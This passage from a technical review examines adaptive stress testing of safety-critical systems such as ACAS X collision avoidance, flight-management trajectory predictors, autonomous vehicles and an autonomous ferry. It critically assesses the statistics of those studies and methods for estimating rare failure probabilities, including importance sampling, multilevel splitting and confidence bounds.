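For encounters between two aircraft, Lee and colleagues drew 100 starting points from a statistical model of US air traffic based on radar records, and ran 2,000 search iterations from each. The simulated sensors had no noise. The pilots obeyed every instruction exactly, after a delay of five seconds for the first and three seconds for any later one. The search controlled everything else the pilots did, and found a near mid-air collision from 18 of the 100 starting points.

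In several of these encounters, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay. An instruction to climb that made sense when the system gave it then sent the now lower aircraft up towards the other. Other failures are less useful to a designer because real pilots seldom behave as the simulated ones did. Some steered hard against the instruction before obeying it, and some suddenly climbed or dived towards an aircraft that was about to pass safely. The simulator also left out the early traffic warnings that make such mistakes even rarer.

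For encounters between three aircraft, the search found near collisions from 25 of 100 starting points with only 1,000 iterations each. These encounters began with all three flying towards the same point, which left them less room to escape, so the higher rate doesn't mean that the search works better with three aircraft.

One three-aircraft failure came from how the systems coordinate. When ACAS X instructs one pilot to climb, it sends a message to the other aircraft's system to keep it from choosing the same direction. The systems decide who climbs and who descends separately for each pair. With aircraft A, B and C, the pairs might settle on A above B, B above C, and C above A. Each aircraft then receives one message to climb and another to descend.

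If only one aircraft receives conflicting messages, it stays level and the others fly around it. In the encounters the search found, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, then got the same vertical instruction and kept closing in on each other without separating in altitude. When Lee and colleagues showed this to the ACAS X developers, they learned that it was a known design flaw, which both the ACAS X and TCAS teams were working on.

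### Where one system fails and the other does not

Lee and colleagues also looked for encounters that end in a near collision with one system but not with the other. They ran two copies of the simulator side by side with the same seeds, one for each system. The reward rises as the tested system comes closer to a collision and the other system stays further from one. They ran 3,000 iterations from each of 2,700 starting points and kept the ten best paths from each.

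| System that fails | System that avoids the collision | Failing paths | Starting points they came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

The result agrees with large direct Monte Carlo studies, which found ACAS X safer overall, but it is weak evidence on its own. Paths from the same starting point tend to be similar, so it is better to count starting points than paths. If the two systems were equally prone to such failures, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 10 would occur by chance about one time in 20.

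The search may also have discarded some failures because its reward adds the other system's miss distance without an upper limit. A harmless encounter in which the tested system misses by 600 feet and the other by 3,000 earns the difference, 2,400 points. A real failure in which the other system misses by 1,000 feet earns 1,000 points plus the event reward, so it ranks below the harmless encounter if the event reward is less than 1,400.

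The individual failures were more informative than the totals. ACAS X tends to alert late, which avoids needless alerts, but some aircraft were climbing or descending too fast for a late alert to help. In one TCAS failure, the delay between instructions and responses made the aircraft cross in altitude three times before they nearly collided.

### An equal-time comparison

The best evidence for the method is a comparison with direct Monte Carlo on the same laptop, from 100 two-aircraft starting points. Lee and colleagues gave both methods the same computing time, which included the tree search's bookkeeping. The tree search found more near collisions as the time limit rose, while direct Monte Carlo found none at any limit. With 100 starting points, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

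However, direct Monte Carlo had to use the same fixed starting points, which may have been a serious handicap. In nearly six million simulated encounters from the same traffic model, a later ACAS X prototype had about one near mid-air collision per 5,700 encounters. At that rate, 200,000 direct runs with a new starting point each time would produce about 35 near collisions, while the tree search found them from 18 starting points using the same number of runs.

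The figure of 35 is only a rough guide, since the simulator in the tree-search tests had perfect sensors and obedient pilots and so may have been safer. But a tester who just wants some failures might do as well by varying the starting point. Tree search has a clearer advantage for finding out how one particular encounter could go wrong.

### Flight plans that confuse a trajectory predictor

In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested software that turns a flight plan into an exact path for the autopilot. A plan lists the waypoints to fly over and the wind at each one. Every turn in the predicted path is an arc with a stated length, angle and radius. A failure occurs when the stated length differs by more than 10 feet from the length implied by the angle and radius.

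The predictor needs the whole plan at once, so the search gets no feedback along the way. It builds a plan of 12 waypoints, using one seed for each, and runs the predictor only at the end. If p is the likelihood of the plan, the reward is

- log p − d for a plan without a failure;
- 100 × (log p − d) for a plan with a failure.

The miss distance d is 100·ln(10/e), where e is the largest error in feet, so d is negative when there is a failure.

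The factor of 100 is meant to make failures stand out, but it has the opposite effect on small ones. For a plan with a log-likelihood of −300, in the range that Moss and colleagues plot for failures, an error of 100 feet gives d = −230 and a reward of −7,000. A safe plan with the same likelihood and a typical d of 400 scores much better, at −700. An error of 3 nautical miles scores about +45,000, so the reward strongly favors searching for large errors.

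Moss and colleagues also changed the rollout so that, halfway through the plan, it uses the best seed found so far instead of a random one. They compared the search with direct Monte Carlo and with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly adjusts its sampling distribution to resemble the best runs so far. Every plan went from San Francisco to Los Angeles, except in a further test that sampled real routes from a navigation database.

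| Method | Failures in 5,000 runs | Run of the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Monte Carlo on real routes | 0 | none |
| Direct Monte Carlo on random plans | 5 | 128 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 |
| Tree search | 4,394 | 61 |

The total of 4,394 failures is weak evidence because each method was tried only once, from a single initial seed. The tree search behaved much like direct Monte Carlo for about 500 runs, then found a productive branch and stayed there. Many of its failures may differ only slightly, as Moss and colleagues acknowledge, so the total is closer to one observation than to thousands. A single trial also doesn't show that tree search finds its first failure sooner. Direct Monte Carlo found a failure about once in 1,000 runs, so it would have a 6 per cent chance of finding one within 61 runs.

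Many of the failures came from two identical consecutive waypoints, and some others from waypoints that were close together. In one example, waypoints 486 feet apart made the predictor extend a turn about 3 nautical miles too far. A seed sets the distance from the previous waypoint, so a seed that puts two waypoints together will do so anywhere in the plan. Reusing the best seed in the middle of a rollout can therefore copy the fault into new plans even without the tree search. Moss and colleagues say that this step sped up the discovery of failures, but they didn't use it in direct Monte Carlo.

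The exploration bonus could not have had much influence once the search had found a large error. With c = 10, a branch tried once in 5,000 runs has a bonus of 29 points, while a bad failure earns a reward of tens of thousands. Progressive widening still kept some exploration going. With k = 10 and α = 0.3, the root gets about 65 seeds in the first 500 runs and another 64 in the remaining 4,500.

The cross-entropy method may have been a weak baseline. Moss and colleagues started it with waypoints about 1 nautical mile apart on average, instead of the natural 50, to encourage short gaps. It then got stuck, and the failures it found were extremely unlikely under the natural distribution. *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, 2021) develops versions of the method meant to avoid getting stuck, but tests them on artificial functions instead of the flight planner.

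The paper reports that the failures found by the tree search were about 13 times as likely as those found by direct Monte Carlo. Its formula for this comparison divides one log-likelihood by another, which cannot produce the values in its table, so 13 is probably a ratio of the likelihoods themselves.

The work still had practical value, because Moss and colleagues gave the predictor's engineers a set of failing plans they could replay. But existing routes showed no sign of danger. The largest error across the 5,000 samples from the navigation database was about two inches.

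### Tree search against neural networks at a crosswalk

Tree search did worse than deep reinforcement learning in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2018), which tested both on a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. The reward included the distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian. In the table, a reward closer to zero means a more likely collision.

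| | One pedestrian, 2 m before the lane's centre | One pedestrian, 4 m before it | Two pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator steps reported for tree search | 491 million | 1.85 million | 1.61 billion |
| Simulator steps per tree search | 4.9 million | 18,500 | 16 million |
| Simulator steps for deep reinforcement learning | 800,000 | 800,000 | 1 million |
| Reward, tree search | −131 | −38 | −161 |
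| Reward, deep reinforcement learning | −62 | −1.7 | −52 |

Koren and colleagues conclude that deep reinforcement learning needs less than 1 per cent as many steps as tree search, but this holds in only two of their three scenarios and depends on how they counted the tree search's steps. They averaged the steps over 100 searches, then multiplied the average by 100 to represent the number needed for confidence in the result. Without that factor, as the table's second row shows, a single tree search took 6 and 16 times as many steps as the neural network in those two scenarios, but one forty-third as many in the third. Even with the factor, the neural network used 43 per cent as many steps as the tree search in the third scenario.

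The neural network's advantage in likelihood is more convincing, although much of it comes from the tree search's use of seeds. The most likely collisions involve almost no sensor noise, but a single seed set both the noise and the pedestrian's movement, so the tree search couldn't remove the noise without also changing the movement. When Koren and colleagues recalculated the tree search's rewards with the noise set to zero, the rewards rose to −71, −15 and −104. In the last scenario, one seed also controlled both pedestrians. The neural network could set every value separately, and it saw the pedestrians' positions and speeds, which the tree search did not.

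In two of the three scenarios, the pedestrian was to blame for the collision, so a designer has little to fix. The third exposed a weakness in the car, which ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road and so had too little time to brake.

*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) repeated the comparison from 32 starting conditions. Tree search found collisions from 21 of them, a neural network given the simulator's state from 29, and a network given only its own previous disturbance from 30. Both networks had to be trained separately for each starting condition. A third network, trained on the whole range of starting conditions at once, found collisions from 25 of the 32. When it could try several starts in the region around each one, it found collisions in all 32 regions.

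Tree search found collisions that were more likely on average than those found by the two separately trained networks, with a mean reward of −193 compared with −230 and −236. But each average covers only the starts where that method succeeded, and tree search may have missed the hardest ones. The third network did best, averaging −148 at the same points. In the later Go-Explore study, tree search found failures in a scenario without a distance score and deep reinforcement learning found none, so neither method is better in general.

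### When each simulation takes a second

Thousands of runs take a long time when the simulator is slow. Lytskjold and Mengshoel (2023), in *Speeding up Adaptive Stress Testing*, worked on this problem for an autonomous ferry whose detailed simulator takes about a second per run. Their search regularly commits to the most visited disturbance at the root and moves the root to the state that follows it. This lets it save the simulator's state at the new root, a step called memoization, so that later runs can start there without replaying the earlier steps.

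They also added two neural networks trained on earlier trees. The rollout network proposes disturbances during rollouts, and the value network adds a prediction to each branch's score. They tested these changes in a much simpler simulator, in which one boat steers towards another that never reacts. They ran 200 searches of 9,000 runs with each version.

| Version | Searches that found a collision |
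|---|---|
| Plain tree search | 71 (35.5%) |
| Early commitment, no networks | 59 (29.5%) |
| Early commitment and value network | 41 (20.5%) |
| Early commitment and rollout network | 74 (37%) |
| Early commitment and both networks | 78 (39%) |

The best version's lead of seven searches over plain tree search could easily be due to chance. The value network on its own clearly did worse than plain tree search. Most of the benefit seems to come from the rollout network, which changes the part of the run that neither the bonus nor widening controls.

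Memoization had a clearer effect, cutting the average time per run on the detailed simulator by 45 per cent, from 0.94 to 0.52 seconds. This is about the expected saving, because starting points spread evenly along a 25-step run leave an average of about 14 steps to simulate. Memoization requires a simulator that can save and restore its state, and the ACAS X prototype could not.

Lytskjold and Mengshoel estimate that the full method could double the search's efficiency. They calculated this from success rates in the simple simulator and running times in the detailed one, rather than measuring it directly. Nearly all of the estimated gain comes from memoization, since the success rate rose by only a tenth.

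On the detailed simulator, the search also found a failure in which a varying delay in the ferry's sensors hid another boat's sharp turn. The ferry sped up to pass and could no longer stop when the danger became clear.

### Applications in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies vary in how much of the method they use. The chip-testing study by Elhagrasy and colleagues used both the bonus and progressive widening. Li and colleagues, who searched for crashes in Hong Kong traffic, kept the bonus but gave the vehicle a fixed set of manoeuvres, so they didn't need widening.

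Li and colleagues also made one of the few direct tests of the bonus. They compared their full method, which switches to the lower confidence bound, with a version that always uses the upper bound. The switch reduced the penalty score for harsh acceleration from 107 to 52 and the score for sharp turns from 50 to 29. The comparison measured how realistic the collisions were but not how often each version found one.

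The success rate of 85 per cent is also hard to interpret, because the study included no comparison with a vehicle making random manoeuvres, which might crash often too. Each search found hundreds of new collision paths, so collisions were not rare once one vehicle began to misbehave.

In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025) applied AST to language models that make decisions from written descriptions of a situation. The disturbances are changes to the prompt, including rewording the same information. According to Li and colleagues, the study used tree search to explore these changes and tested models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2.

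The upper-confidence bonus and progressive widening work differently when the search varies prompts. If the search chooses from a short list of changes, it can try them all at every node and widening adds little, but if it generates new wordings freely, widening matters as much as it does for gusts of wind. Language models also often sample their words at random, so the same prompt can lead to different decisions. Unless the tester can control that randomness, replaying a failure may not reproduce it, and a branch's average will reflect chance as well as the effect of the prompt.

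Other recent methods do without the tree:

- *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) trains a fast model to predict failures and corrects it as real results arrive. Bayesian optimisation, which weighs predicted results against uncertainty, chooses the next test.
- *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) draws tests at random but gives priority to the most difficult tasks, where it expects failures to cluster.
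- *DreamTest* (2026) uses a learned model of the environment to predict which starting setups will fail, and guides a genetic algorithm or a simple local search with those predictions.

These methods choose a whole test case at once, so they don't need a tree of successive disturbances. The papers don't show whether the methods would beat tree search when a failure depends on a long sequence of disturbances.

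*DreamTest* also points out a flaw in how researchers count failures. Some searches start from failures recorded during the system's training and get credit for finding them again. The study therefore reruns every case on the final system and counts only new failures. A similar rule would make the flight-planner comparison easier to interpret, because its tree search returned to the same branch thousands of times.

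### Which part of the search deserves the credit?

Lee and colleagues used the same c, k and α in every ACAS X experiment. Moss and colleagues left out their sensitivity analysis of these settings "for brevity", and Moss's thesis doesn't include it either. Koren and colleagues tried several run lengths, while Lytskjold and Mengshoel varied the neural networks and the early commitment. None of these studies reports a test in which only c, k or α changes.

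The equal-time ACAS X test shows that, from a fixed starting point, it helps to return to promising disturbances. The test compares the search with direct Monte Carlo, which is the same search with k and α both set to 1. With those settings, a node may add a new seed on every visit, so every run starts with a fresh seed and continues as a random rollout. The test doesn't show that 0.5·N^0.85 is a good limit, or that the bonus helped to choose which disturbances to revisit.

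A simpler search might have done equally well. It could keep the best list of seeds found so far, replace the seeds after a randomly chosen step, and keep the new list if it scores higher. This would use the miss distance and exact replay, but no averages, bonus or widening. If the ACAS X miss distance was in feet, the tree search was already close to greedy, so the two searches might behave alike. None of the aircraft, crosswalk or ferry studies included such a baseline.

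The best evidence that tree search improves on local search alone comes from Zhang and colleagues' falsification study, which also varied c. But their tree chose among a fixed set of input regions, so a tester can't use the results to set c, k or α for a search over random seeds.

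## What does the search reveal about how likely failure is?

An adaptive search chooses each run based on the results of earlier runs, so the share of its runs that fail is not an estimate of the failure probability. In the flight-planner test, 88 per cent of the tree search's runs failed, compared with 0.1 per cent of the direct Monte Carlo runs. To estimate the probability, testers have to correct for how the search chose its runs or make new runs after it has finished.

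### The bias of a search that learns

Suppose 1% of first gusts are bad, 10% of runs that start with a bad gust fail, and no other runs fail. The true failure probability is then 0.1%, so direct Monte Carlo would produce about two failures in 2,000 runs. A search that starts half of its 2,000 runs with a bad gust would produce about 100 failures, a failure rate of 5%, which is 50 times the true probability.

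A tester who knows how common bad gusts are can correct for how often the search chose them. The failure rate after a bad gust is 100 in 1,000, and multiplying it by the natural frequency of 1 in 100 gives 0.001 again. The search also decides when to stop visiting a branch, and this correction does not remove the bias that causes in the branch's average. Suppose a branch fails half the time, and the search returns for a second run only if the first one fails. Half the time, the first run passes and the average stays at 0. The other half, the average after two runs is equally likely to be 1 or 0.5, which gives a mean of 0.75. The expected average is therefore 0.375, although the true rate is 0.5.

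UCB1 is less crude, but it also neglects branches whose early runs produce few failures. Counting failures over all runs therefore overestimates the probability of failure, while the average for a single branch tends to be too low. In a deep tree, a branch's average combines both errors because the search also favors dangerous disturbances further down.

The share of runs that fail in a search can be much higher than the probability of failure. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* describes a test of a neural network that detects runways from camera images. Of the 999 runs the search chose, 571 failed, but the estimated failure probability was only 0.0058. Direct Monte Carlo would have produced about six failures in the same number of runs. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found near collisions from 18 of 100 starting points, which doesn't imply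 an 18 per cent risk per encounter.

### A path density is not a probability

Lee and colleagues describe the density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one of their near collisions as an "unnormalized measure of likelihood". A density's value depends on the units, and it becomes a probability only when we multiply it by a range of disturbances, so such a small density doesn't necessarily mean that the risk is tiny.

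In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino use a landing problem from 2023 that is simple enough to solve exactly. An aircraft approaches a runway in ten steps. At each step the wind pushes it sideways by a random distance with standard deviation 0.03, and the landing fails if the aircraft ends up more than 1 from the centre line. If it starts on the centre line, the most likely failure is a push of 0.1 in the same direction at every step.

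That path has a density of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹³, but the probability of failing from that starting point is 5.6 × 10⁻²⁶. If we measure the same distances in units a hundred times smaller, the density falls to 1.3 × 10⁻³³ and the probability stays the same. Depending on the units, the density can therefore be trillions of times higher than the probability or millions of times lower.

A change of units multiplies the density of every path of a given length by the same factor, so it can change the ranking of paths only if their lengths differ. Lee and colleagues' first example ends after 36 seconds and their second after 48. The second has a density about 12 times as high, but the simulator takes one step per second, so that density contains 12 more factors, and a change of units could reverse the ranking.

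Lipkis and Agogino go further and call these densities meaningless even in relative terms, because the density at one point doesn't show how wide the surrounding failure region is. Suppose gust strength is normally distributed, and the system fails if a gust is between 3 and 3.01 standard deviations above the mean or more than 3.1 below it. The most likely failure is a gust exactly 3 standard deviations above the mean, but the narrow region containing it holds only 4 per cent of the total failure probability.

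### When the search finds nothing

If a system fails with probability p, the chance that n independent runs are all safe is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent gives p ≈ ln 20 / n, or about 3/n. After 2,000 safe runs, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 0.15 per cent. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, apply the rule to a target of one failure in a billion and find that meeting it takes about three billion runs without a failure.

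If a tree search finds no failures, its total number of runs does not give a bound on the probability of failure because, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, the search may have missed a failure.

Suppose 1 in 500 first disturbances always leads to failure, so p is 0.2 per cent. Two thousand direct runs would miss the failure 2 per cent of the time. A tree search with 2,000 runs has only about 320 seeds at its root, and there is a 53 per cent chance that none produces a dangerous disturbance. A tester who applied the 3/n rule to all 2,000 runs would therefore report too low a limit on p more than half the time.

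The 320 runs that introduced those seeds still give a weaker bound, because they are ordinary direct Monte Carlo runs and the widening rule fixes their number in advance. If all 320 are safe, the failure probability from that starting point is below about 0.9 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Testers who log these runs separately get a small direct Monte Carlo study without any extra runs.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the tester chose n before seeing any results. Ray and Thakkar explain that an ordinary confidence interval holds for one planned sample size, and that stopping when the interval looks good raises the true error rate. They instead use confidence sequences, which are wider but hold at every sample size at once, so a tester can stop at any time.

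### Weighting each failure

Importance sampling draws dangerous disturbances more often than nature does and then gives each failure a smaller weight. Let p(x) be the natural probability of a sequence x, q(x) the probability with which the tester draws it, and f(x) equal to 1 if it fails and 0 otherwise. Then

failure probability = Σ p(x)·f(x) = Σ q(x)·[p(x)/q(x)]·f(x)

The second sum is an average over runs drawn from q, in which each failure has weight p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. For a run with many steps, the weight is the product of the ratios at each step.

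In the gust example, bad gusts occur in nature with probability 0.01 and the tester draws them with probability 0.5, so each failure has a weight of 0.02. With 100 failures in 2,000 runs, the estimated failure probability is 100 × 0.02 / 2,000, or 0.001. Its typical error is about 10 per cent, and direct Monte Carlo would need about 100,000 runs to match that.

The method requires q to be above zero for every sequence that can fail. A very small q is almost as bad as zero, because the estimate is correct on average but far too low or far too high in any single test. Suppose the system has a second kind of failure, also with a natural probability of 0.001, but q draws it only once in a million runs, which gives it a weight of 1,000. In 2,000 runs there is a 99.8 per cent chance that it never appears, and the estimate is then about half the true value of 0.002. If it appears once, it adds 1,000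 / 2,000, which raises the estimate to about 0.5.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. The paper estimates how often a language model produces a specified failure in response to a fixed prompt. The same failure can be worded in many ways, so q has to cover all the likely wordings.

The exploration bonus can't supply q. Given the results so far, UCB1 always picks the branch with the highest score, so any failure that starts with another branch has a q of zero. Choosing branches at random, with higher probabilities for higher scores, would solve this if the branches were fixed categories such as "up" and "down".

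Weighting the runs would not be enough to estimate the probability of failure when disturbances are continuous. In nature, the chance of repeating an earlier gust exactly is zero, so every repeat run would get a weight of zero and only the fresh draws would count. An estimate needs a distribution spread around the dangerous disturbances, but the tree provides only a list of individual ones.

### Learning where to sample

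Lipkis and Agogino, at NASA, build such a distribution in two phases. First, they use deep reinforcement learning to find the most likely disturbance that leads towards failure from each state. This captures correlations that raise the risk of failure, such as wind that keeps pushing the aircraft further in the direction it has already drifted. Second, they draw a natural disturbance at each step and, 95 per cent of the time, add the learned disturbance to it. The weight is the ratio of the natural density to the density of this mixture.

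The method was tested on the landing problem with slightly varied starting positions. The true failure probability is 4.0 × 10⁻¹³, so direct Monte Carlo would need about 2.5 trillion runs on average to see one failure. After 25,000 training runs and 10 million sampled runs, the method's estimate was 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, 19 per cent too low.

That is a large saving, but the aircraft in this problem never steers, and the standard deviation of the estimate was 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. Lipkis and Agogino also report that partly trained policies consistently give estimates that are too low, and that quality tends to decline in longer runs. Drawing from the natural distribution 5 per cent of the time limits the weight to 20 at each step, but over ten steps the limit is 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion.

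Another way to build q is to multiply the natural probability of each run by a factor that grows exponentially with a score. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) proves that this raises the share of failures if and only if failures score higher than safe runs. A misleading score is therefore a problem here, as it is in tree search.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* presents a method that samples disturbances from a normal distribution whose mean and spread depend on the current state. The study compared it with direct Monte Carlo and a version of the cross-entropy method that ignores the state. Each method had 50,000 runs per trial, and the table shows the average size of the error over ten trials.

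| System | Failures per 100,000 runs | Direct Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.6 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The state-dependent method did best on all four systems. Its 6 per cent error on the pendulum is about as small as the study could measure, because the value it was compared against was estimated from 10 million direct runs with about 200 failures and has an error of about 7 per cent.

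The pendulum also shows how a wrong estimate can look precise. It can fall to the left or to the right, but the cross-entropy method learned to push it only one way, so its estimate was about half the true probability. The estimates varied by only about 5 percentage points across the ten trials, so repeating them would not have revealed the error. A search that keeps returning to one kind of failure could cause the same underestimate.

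### Splitting runs that come close

Multilevel splitting estimates the failure probability without weights based on densities. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the method divides the approach to the rare event into levels, copies each run that reaches a new level, and continues the copies from there. For example, if a failure means passing within 100 feet, the first two levels might be at 1,000 and 500 feet.

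1. The tester starts 1,000 natural runs, and 100 of them come within 1,000 feet.
2. The tester makes ten copies of each of these from the moment it crossed the level. Of the 1,000 copies, 50 come within 500 feet.
3. The tester makes 20 copies of each of those. Of these 1,000 copies, 40 come within 100 feet.

The estimated failure probability is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.04, or 0.0002. Direct Monte Carlo would produce 0.6 failures on average in 3,000 runs, whereas splitting produced 40.

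Splitting suits the seed-based simulators used in AST. To copy a run, the tester replays its seeds up to the step where it reached the level, then draws new ones. The tester needs only exact replay and a miss distance, not the density of any disturbance, so splitting would work with a compiled program such as the ACAS X prototype. Replaying the earlier steps takes extra computing time.

The 40 failures are weaker evidence than 40 independent ones, because copies share their early steps and may all descend from a few of the original runs. Copying also helps only if the levels mark real progress towards failure. In the earlier example, where the car must go fast and then brake, robustness first moves away from failure and then towards it. A failing run would cross all the levels at once during the final braking, so copying would gain almost nothing.

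Subset simulation is a version of splitting that sets its levels from the data. According to *SCARCE* (2026), it needs roughly 100,000 runs to estimate a probability of about 1 in 100,000, compared with 10 million for simple Monte Carlo. But it uses the same runs to set the levels and to estimate the probability of reaching them, so the estimate depends on the path the search took. *SCARCE* also learns its measure of progress from data, because some failures, such as a language model breaking its safety policy, have no natural miss distance.

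In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests automated driving, some practitioners said they already used subset simulation and similar techniques. They saw scenarios with many dimensions as a key limitation.

### Search first, estimate second

Some tests don't need a failure rate, such as those meant to diagnose why a system fails. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied AST and a diffusion-based sampling method to a commercial self-driving truck system, and both found rare failures where direct Monte Carlo had found none. The study used these failures to diagnose how perception errors cause them.

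Testers who need a failure rate can estimate it from a model fitted to the search results. The Bayesian method used on the runway detector does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts where failures lie and how uncertain each prediction is. The method chooses runs by three rules in turn. The first explores inputs where the predictions are uncertain, the second refines the predicted boundary between safe and failing inputs, and the third samples from the predicted failure region.

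If the system always responds to a given input in the same way, the method evaluates the fitted model on a grid of 500 by 500 inputs and weights each point by its natural likelihood. Bias in the choice of runs then affects the estimate only through the model. If the system responds randomly, the method uses the observed results and has to weight them, so it replaces the first two rules, which pick the single best input, with random draws whose probabilities it can calculate.

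The study tested each rule alone on a problem with two separate failure regions, using 90 runs and five repetitions.

| Rule | Runs that failed | Error in the estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Explore uncertain inputs | 4% | 4% |
| Refine the boundary | 41% | 94% |
| Sample predicted failures | 71% | 22% |
| All three in turn | 30% | 4% |

Exploration alone found few failures but estimated their probability well, while the two rules that found the most failures gave the worst estimates. A high failure count can mean that the search has settled on one region. These tests had only two inputs, though, and a grid is impossible for a run with 50 disturbances.

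A safer approach is to discard the search's runs and draw new ones for the estimate. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, first search for a region where failures are common. They then draw each new run from that region with probability α and from the natural distribution otherwise. The natural draws keep every weight below W = 1/(1 − α) and cover failures that the search missed. With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

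weighted average + sqrt(2V·ln(2/β) / N) + 7W·ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

where N is the number of new runs and V is the variance of their weighted results. The bound holds however biased the search was, because the new runs are independent.

In a test with a simulated quadrotor, failure was not rare; its true probability was about 0.0137. With a million runs, the method gave an upper bound of 0.0138, a modest improvement on the 0.0143 from direct Monte Carlo.

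For very rare failures, this bound can be worse than the 3/n rule. Its last term remains even when no run fails, and at 95 per cent confidence with α = 0.15 it is about 10/N. A tester would therefore need at least 10 million runs to certify a failure probability below one in a million with this bound, but only 3 million direct runs without a failure with the 3/n rule.

Ray and Thakkar's tool, DiSE, avoids some of this work by dividing a program's inputs into regions, proving that some are safe and sampling from the rest. It searches adaptively, choosing at each step the action with the greatest expected gain for the effort required. Its estimate remains valid because it samples at random within each region, the natural probability of each region is known, and it uses confidence sequences.

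If DiSE can prove that everything outside a region of probability w is safe, n safe runs inside that region give an upper bound of about 3w/n on the total failure probability. With w = 0.001, certifying a failure rate of one in a billion takes about 3 million runs instead of 3 billion. In tests where failures were rare but concentrated in particular regions, DiSE needed up to a hundred times fewer runs than plain sampling. However, DiSE needs the program's source code, so testers who have only a compiled program would have to use splitting or many independent runs.
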